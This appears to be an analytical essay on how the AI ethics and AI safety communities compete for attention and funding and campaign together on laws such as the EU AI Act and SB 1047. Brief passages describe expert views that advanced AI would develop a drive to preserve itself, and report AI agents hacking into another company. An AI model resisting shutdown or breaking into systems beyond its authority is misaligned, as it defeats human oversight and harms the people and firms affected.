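*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a better compromise between ticking everything and naming one thing. It asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The five most common choices were:

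- Weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8 percent.
- Centralisation of power, with 23.5 percent.
- Disinformation and influence, with 22.1 percent.
- Loss of a shared sense of reality, with 21.6 percent.
- Dangerous capabilities, with 21.6 percent.

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so even the most popular one got only about twice that. Concerns associated with ethics and with safety both rank near the top, and the experts as a group don't appear to have focused on only one of them. But each total covers a single risk, so finding out whether individual experts chose both kinds would require counting how many of the 272 chose, for example, both centralisation of power and dangerous capabilities.

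In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of them safety researchers. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Experts can evidently think that researchers should be concerned about these risks and also that the risks are overstated.

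Field found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. None of the nine statements Field asked about concerns bias, surveillance or any other present harm, so although the clusters resemble the two-camp story, someone in the "tool" group might care passionately about discrimination or not at all. In the open comments, one expert wrote that the pressing risk was companies using AI unethically. Another, much like Kasirzadeh, thought that catastrophe could come from slow, accumulating harms to society.

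Field also randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short passages about AI. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. The experts' opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that one alarming essay will shift a researcher's concerns.

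A smaller poll from October 2026 suggests that both kinds of worry are now common. The technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most saw the greatest dangers in how people might use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the 64 percent could easily be off by nine or ten points.

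### Editors, funders and legislators

Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of voters worry about both bias and extinction, and a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI. The survey result would be the same whether the committee spent nine days on extinction and one on bias, or the reverse. Voters can worry more about one risk without worrying less about the other, but the committee has to divide a fixed number of days. Legislators also listen to their staff, experts and donors, and Metcalf's complaint about safety-linked fellowships in Congress concerned that kind of influence. An editor may pick the extinction story because it is new, even if readers care more about bias.

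The distraction claim was largely about these people from the beginning. Joy Buolamwini complained in 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislative attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the findings with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

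Competition for money might work differently from competition for committee time. A donor who gives to AI safety because he wants to save as many lives as possible might otherwise have given to malaria charities. If so, his donation reduces funding for malaria charities, not for AI ethics. But when a foundation has a fixed budget for technology and society, a grant to one field may well reduce what is left for the other.

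The main attempt to study institutions is a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. He compared new policies, Google searches, prominent ethicists' Twitter followings and grants to ethics organisations before and after the open letters of that spring. Häggström thinks the results point quite clearly to a substantial net gain for AI ethics during the rest of the year.

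The grants are the most concrete evidence. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been considering these before the letters came out. A few grants from one foundation are also weak evidence about the field's total income.

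The data on searches and followers have a more serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the pause letter, and interest in AI was already rising after ChatGPT. Searches and followers could therefore have grown without the letter, as coverage would have in the newspaper example. Grunewald tried to allow for this with a statistical model that separated interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Most of the effects on ethics topics were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to moderately reduce searches about copyright and moderately increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely.

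Grunewald's policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that legislators and officials care only about extinction. Days later, the British government held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald accepts that this is some evidence of crowding out, but thinks it is weak because an international summit naturally concentrates on dangers that cross borders. The organisers also said that other bodies were dealing with the rest, though an ethicist could reply that distraction usually happens by leaving problems to others.

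*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. The paper and Häggström both rely partly on Grunewald, so the three should not count as independent findings. Grunewald himself came to think that arguing over distraction was a poor use of time, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would stop doing it. Legislators, however, have to divide their time before everyone agrees on the risks.

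The measurements that would test the claim on institutions are mostly missing:

- Yearly funding for each field, using the same definitions for both and including companies and governments. Lovely could find an estimate only for safety.
- The number of hearings, expert witnesses and staff hours that legislatures devote to each kind of harm, before and after the spring of 2023.
- What editors and funders turned down, such as proposals on bias that lost to proposals on extinction.

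The first two would show whether ethics lost ground, but only the third comes close to showing that safety was the reason. Comparing these results with another technology issue, such as online privacy, would help separate the effect of the open letters from a general rise in interest. If hearings on biased software fell while hearings on privacy held steady, the fixed pool would be the more likely explanation.

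The wave of publicity in September 2026 offers another chance to count. It won't be a clean test, because about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into another company that summer, and legislators would have had reason to hold hearings about that even if Coxon had kept his job.

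## Shared policy goals, joint campaigns and their limits

If AI ethics and AI safety compete for legislators' time, one solution is for both to ask for the same things. People on both sides have proposed this, but their proposals often combine the claim that the two sides already agree with the advice that they should act together. The claim can be checked against the positions each side has taken. The advice has to be judged separately, because groups that agree on very little could still benefit from acting together, and groups that agree on everything could be harmed by it, for instance if one is so unpopular in a legislature that its support would cause the other's bill to fail.

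### Agreement without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas take the main idea of *Bridging the gap* from constitutional law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. He describes people moving to something more particular whenever they disagree about an abstraction. Two judges might, without having to persuade each other, both rule that the police needed a warrant to search a phone, one because she values privacy and the other because he reads the constitution literally.

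Stix and Maas think such agreements are useful when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They believe that AI policy meets both conditions, though they admit that others might not find it urgent enough. They suggest four areas:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One side worries about criminals and disinformation, the other about the open development of advanced AI.
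- International rules on military AI, where activists and lawyers with near-term and long-term concerns had already worked together.
- Protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation.
- Limits on tools that let authorities monitor people and shape their behaviour. One side objects to surveillance today, while the other fears that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

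Their evidence that unity helps comes from three older technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and missed a chance to influence policy together. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three selected cases can't show that unity produced the successes. The missile scientists also shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence, so they agreed on reasons as well as policy, and their success is weak evidence about allies who agree only on policy.

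Stix and Maas acknowledge that agreements with unstated reasons can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out their limits. Such agreements can also cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and changes nothing. They therefore want allies to stick to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme that specifies its tests.

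### Two cases for a coalition

Stix and Maas let the two sides keep their different views of the problem. Gideon Futerman, who works mainly on solar geoengineering, went further in *We are fighting a shared battle*, written in spring 2023. He argues that both kinds of harm have the same source, a few AI companies that, without any oversight, make decisions affecting everyone.

He argues that if current models are only "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them, companies are using talk of general intelligence to gain power and excuse the harm they already do. If the models are close to superintelligence, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, he wants to slow or stop the research, reduce the hype and subject the companies to public scrutiny. He would regulate research as well as products, partly because research brings companies money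 and influence that make a later release more likely. He wants the two communities to campaign together without merging.

One reader objected that it matters a great deal whether superintelligence is a danger. If it isn't, the reader argued, the harms are much smaller and the benefits of AI may outweigh them, just as wind farms can be worth building although they kill birds. Futerman replied that he was addressing people who already think the risks of the present course are too high. The objection therefore doesn't undermine his advice, but limiting the discussion to people who agree weakens his claim that the two sides essentially have the same goals.

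Another reader predicted that safety and ethics researchers would both call for evaluations of AI systems and then disagree seriously about which ones. Futerman replied that both kinds should be run, since every extra hurdle slows the companies down. This works if the company pays for the tests, but less well if a public laboratory has the staff for only one set.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, rely less on a shared diagnosis. Zachary Arnold is a lawyer and Helen Toner a former OpenAI board member, and both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" helps industry lobbyists, who dismiss both concerns, and they list six policies that could satisfy both camps:

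- Public agencies with enough money and skilled staff to regulate AI.
- Better science for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.
- Independent audits, under a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.
- A public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate.
- Disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management.
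- Clear rules on who is liable for harm.

They say that advocates on both sides have already called for outside audits and agree in broad terms on liability. The list is more concrete than most appeals for unity. For example, it would require certificates for some of the systems that federal agencies buy. But all six policies concern who has information, who checks it and who pays for damage. None of them determines what companies may build, how customers may use it, what auditors should look for or which harms courts should count.

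### The record of joint action

The table covers the main cases since 2023.

| Campaign | AI ethics | AI safety | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief on general-purpose AI in the EU, April 2023 | AI Now, DAIR and Mozilla staff led it | Dan Hendrycks, Häggström and six people from GovAI signed as individuals | Legal duties for original developers |
| Letter to the US Congress, October 2023 | Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing a biased algorithm | Future of Life Institute | Federal licensing |
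| SB 1047 in California, 2024 | Mozilla raised concerns about open models | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it | No common position |
| Federal bar on state AI laws, 2025 | AI Now opposed it | Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it | States should stay free to regulate |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept behind it | Hinton and Bengio signed | No common position |
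| Letters on the EU's AI Act, 2025 and 2026 | Digital rights groups opposed delay | Bengio and Stuart Russell wanted enforcement against the riskiest models | The Act should take effect, though they defended different parts |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions and progressive groups took part | Future of Life Institute published it | Independent oversight and traceable responsibility |

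The first case is the best evidence for shared goals. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act attached most duties to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so a model with no particular use largely escaped them. A later version covered the original developers but exempted them if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) called this a dangerous loophole in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. They argued that a firm that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data, so making the buyer solely responsible would leave nobody able to fix the problem. The Mozilla Foundation said Europe should regulate these systems across their life cycle.

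More than 60 people signed the brief, about three weeks after the pause letter and two weeks after DAIR's angry reply to it. They included Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, who has called existential risk a ghost story. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in May, also signed, as did Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a reply to that statement the day after it appeared. AlgorithmWatch endorsed the brief while calling talk of doom a "red herring". Whatever they thought of one another's forecasts, they all supported the same legal change when the quarrel was at its most heated.

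Safety researchers, however, signed a brief that gives only the ethics side's reasons. It covers hate speech, discrimination, leaked personal data and mistaken identification by facial recognition, and does not mention losing control of AI. Safety researchers had their own reasons to sign, since dangerous abilities also arise during training, long before any customer is involved. None of the nine institutions that signed focuses on existential risk. That may mean little, because many research institutes leave their staff to sign such texts personally, but a personal signature does not commit the signer's organisation to lobbying.

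That autumn, the AI Now Institute, whose leaders had helped to lead the brief, joined a statement by civil society delegates to Britain's AI Safety Summit. The delegates urged governments to put regulation of well-established harms first, and named software that sets workers' pay and systems that decide who gets benefits. The institute had welcomed safety researchers' signatures on a brief about a law covering general-purpose models, but it opposed their priorities at the summit.

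Encode Justice comes closest to combining ethics and safety concerns in one organisation. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment software. In October 2023 it and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress for a licensing system, in a letter whose title referred to both present harms and emerging threats. It is only one youth group, but it kept its original concern while supporting safety legislation.

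### SB 1047 and the federal bar

Encode Justice also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and protect whistleblowers. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discuss the veto in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

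Most of the loudest opposition came from technology companies and investors. But Mozilla, an institutional signatory of the European brief, also joined Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organisations that promote open models, in writing to the bill's author with concerns about its effect on such models. Newsom's own objection resembled an AI ethics argument. He complained that the bill's criteria included a model's size but not whether people used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A governor under pressure from industry might have used any respectable argument, so his objection doesn't show that ethicists opposed the bill. It does show how easily an opponent can use one side's priorities against the other side's bill, which is part of what Arnold and Toner warned about.

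In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill that relies on published safety plans and incident reports. These are close to two of the policies on Arnold and Toner's shared list, which makes the law a modest success for that list, though it may only mean that companies accept disclosure more readily than liability. SB 53 also kept the focus on very large models, so it did little for people wrongly cut off by a benefits system.

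Ethics and safety advocates found it easier to jointly oppose the proposed federal bar on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of AI Now testified against the idea, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it in The New York Times. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

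People can oppose a measure like this without agreeing on much else. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, and other states were considering bills on catastrophic risk, so the bar threatened both agendas. Someone could vote against it to save Colorado's law without caring about the other states' bills. The 40 state attorneys general who also objected had a reason unrelated to either field, because the bar would have reduced their powers.

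### Superintelligence and the pro-human coalition

The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence tested whether AI ethicists would sign a text based on AI safety arguments. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

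An ethicist might want to stop the companies' race and still refuse to sign a call to ban superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as an incoherent idea, and signing a ban on it suggests that it could exist. Critics like Bender see talk of superintelligence as advertising for the companies, so for them signing would be counterproductive. The safety researchers who signed the European brief did not have this problem, since few of them doubt that present harms are real.

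The institute's next large coalition reduced this difficulty by choosing a broader subject. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which grew out of a January meeting in New Orleans, condemns a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and decision-makers. It lists dangers to jobs, privacy, civil liberties, families and faith. It also criticizes an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a complaint close to Gebru and Torres's about transhumanism. DAIR had accused the same institute of longtermism three years earlier.

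The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, conservative media voices, unions and progressive organisations among the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The declaration's principles include independent safety standards, protection against companies writing their own rules, and a way to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. This alliance is larger than one between ethics and safety, but its breadth makes it weak evidence of shared goals. If a conservative research group and a union federation can endorse the same text, ethicists and safety researchers could probably do so while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

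### Two campaigns for one law

Events in Europe after 2023 also complicate the brief's hopeful picture. The final AI Act of 2024 includes duties for developers of general-purpose models, as Gebru and her co-signatories wanted, but many others had lobbied for them too. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) records another letter supporting such duties, which the institute, an anti-monopoly group, also signed.

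Once the law was in place, different people defended different parts of it. In Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), digital rights, consumer and civil society groups voiced fears for accountability and fundamental rights. In 2026 rights and consumer organisations repeated the case in an *Open Letter* against the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that they said went far beyond its stated purpose of technical changes. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter to the Commission's leadership about general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The letter urged the Commission to use all its powers to enforce the rules on these models, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director also signed.

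These campaigns don't conflict, and the same person could sign all three letters. But the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those are the rules rights groups most wanted. An advocate who cared only about the most capable models could have found the delay tolerable.

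### Where the aims part

The clearest policy disagreement is about which systems a law should cover. Safety advocates often favour a threshold based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, which a company can check before release. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and SB 1047 initially used 10²⁶. The software that ethicists worry about falls far below both thresholds. For example, fitting a standard regression to a million benefit claims with 100 variables each takes about 10¹⁰ operations, a million billion times fewer than the European threshold. The 2023 brief, written before either threshold existed, warned that a definition limited to new text and image generators would miss many harmful models. It recommended also covering versatile statistical models for predicting health risks or allocating welfare.

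A compute threshold is still reasonable if the aim is to find the few models that might have unprecedented abilities, and it spares small firms. The two sides can therefore agree on a law with separate rules for powerful models and for high-risk uses, as in the AI Act. They disagree again when politicians will pass or enforce only one set of rules.

Open models are harder to compromise on, partly because they also divide people within each camp. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) notes that the brief did not treat open-source AI separately. That omission may have made it easier for Mozilla's president and GovAI's researchers to sign the same text. SB 1047 made the question hard to avoid, because a developer who publishes a model can't switch off everyone else's copies. A safety researcher may see that as a reason to hold the model back, while an ethicist may see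 open publication as the only way for outsiders to examine the model or avoid depending on a few companies. Stix and Maas predicted this kind of breakdown, where an agreement holds until someone asks a question it left open.

Licensing looks more promising as a shared goal because the 2023 letter to Congress supported it as a way to address both present and future harms, but it could also concentrate the industry. Under a licensing system, a company must show that its product is safe before selling it, as a drug maker does. When OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended licences to the Senate in May 2023, many critics suspected that he wanted to keep smaller competitors out. Safety advocates may accept some concentration if it leaves regulators with only a few laboratories to watch, but people whose main complaint is the companies' power see concentration as part of the harm.

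The two sides also tend to ask for different bans. Ethicists have campaigned against particular uses, such as police facial recognition and software that claims to read workers' emotions, and the AI Act prohibits some of these. The superintelligence statement calls for a ban on a kind of system, whatever its intended use. The two approaches overlap on autonomous weapons, where Stix and Maas saw early cooperation. Elsewhere they are compatible but separate, since a ban on emotion recognition would not slow a frontier laboratory and a ban on superintelligence would not remove existing cameras.

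People on the two sides also disagree about how much proof legislators should need. The superintelligence statement puts the burden on developers, who would have to wait for a scientific consensus. Opponents of such measures want evidence of dangerous abilities first, but safety advocates reply that it may be too late by then. In August 2024, legislators amended SB 1047 to remove the attorney general's power to sue a company for careless safety practices before a disaster had happened.

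Ethicists point to documented harms, but in the European brief Gebru and her co-signatories also called for precaution. They argued that nobody could foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so developers should address its risks before problems appeared. A safety researcher could use the same argument about dangerous abilities that no test has yet found. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to act under uncertainty than about which uncertain harms justify action.

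Testing is another difficulty. Arnold and Toner want more money for measuring AI systems, because today's tests are crude and companies can choose the flattering results. The brief agrees that no reliable standard exists but warns that a law endorsing narrow tests could produce a box-ticking exercise. Both positions make sense, but they would lead an agency to act differently. Following Arnold and Toner, it would want a short list of standard tests as soon as possible. Following the brief, it would consult widely, including with people outside industry, before settling on any.

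### Shared goals or a shared opponent

Arnold and Toner point out that a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy". The two groups do share opponents, but that doesn't give them a shared programme. Their opponents also change from one dispute to the next. Futerman treats the AI companies as the source of the danger, yet the head of one of them opposed the federal bar, as the ethicists did.

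Allies may also differ over how long they can wait. Leicht argues in *The Night Before Preemption* that people who want fast AI development are running out of time in the fight over state laws, because AI is unpopular and regulating it is popular. Safety advocates, he says, think delay helps them. Someone trying to recover benefits that an algorithm cut is harmed by every month of delay, so she may prefer a weak law now to a strong one after the next election. Safety advocates who expect dangerous systems within a few years also have a reason to hurry, but it concerns the most capable models.

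The two sides share policy goals as well as opponents. In 2023, people on both sides put their names to the demand that developers answer for their models, despite strong social reasons to refuse. The six policies on Arnold and Toner's list would remain useful to both sides even if the industry stopped resisting. It is uncertain how much each side would give up for the other's part of the agenda.

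A British coalition against Sunday trading split when one side accepted a compromise. In 1986 churches and the shopworkers' union helped defeat a bill that would have let shops open freely on Sundays. The churches wanted to protect the Sabbath and the union its members' day off. In the 1990s the union came to accept a compromise on Sunday opening that included safeguards for staff, and Parliament passed one in 1994 over the objections of the churches' campaign.

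The American argument over state laws could lead to a similar bargain. Congress could set strict rules for the developers of the most powerful models and, in the same bill, override state laws on discrimination in hiring and lending. Safety advocates would have to decide whether to accept the bill. Ethicists would face the same decision if a bill kept the discrimination laws but barred states from regulating powerful models.
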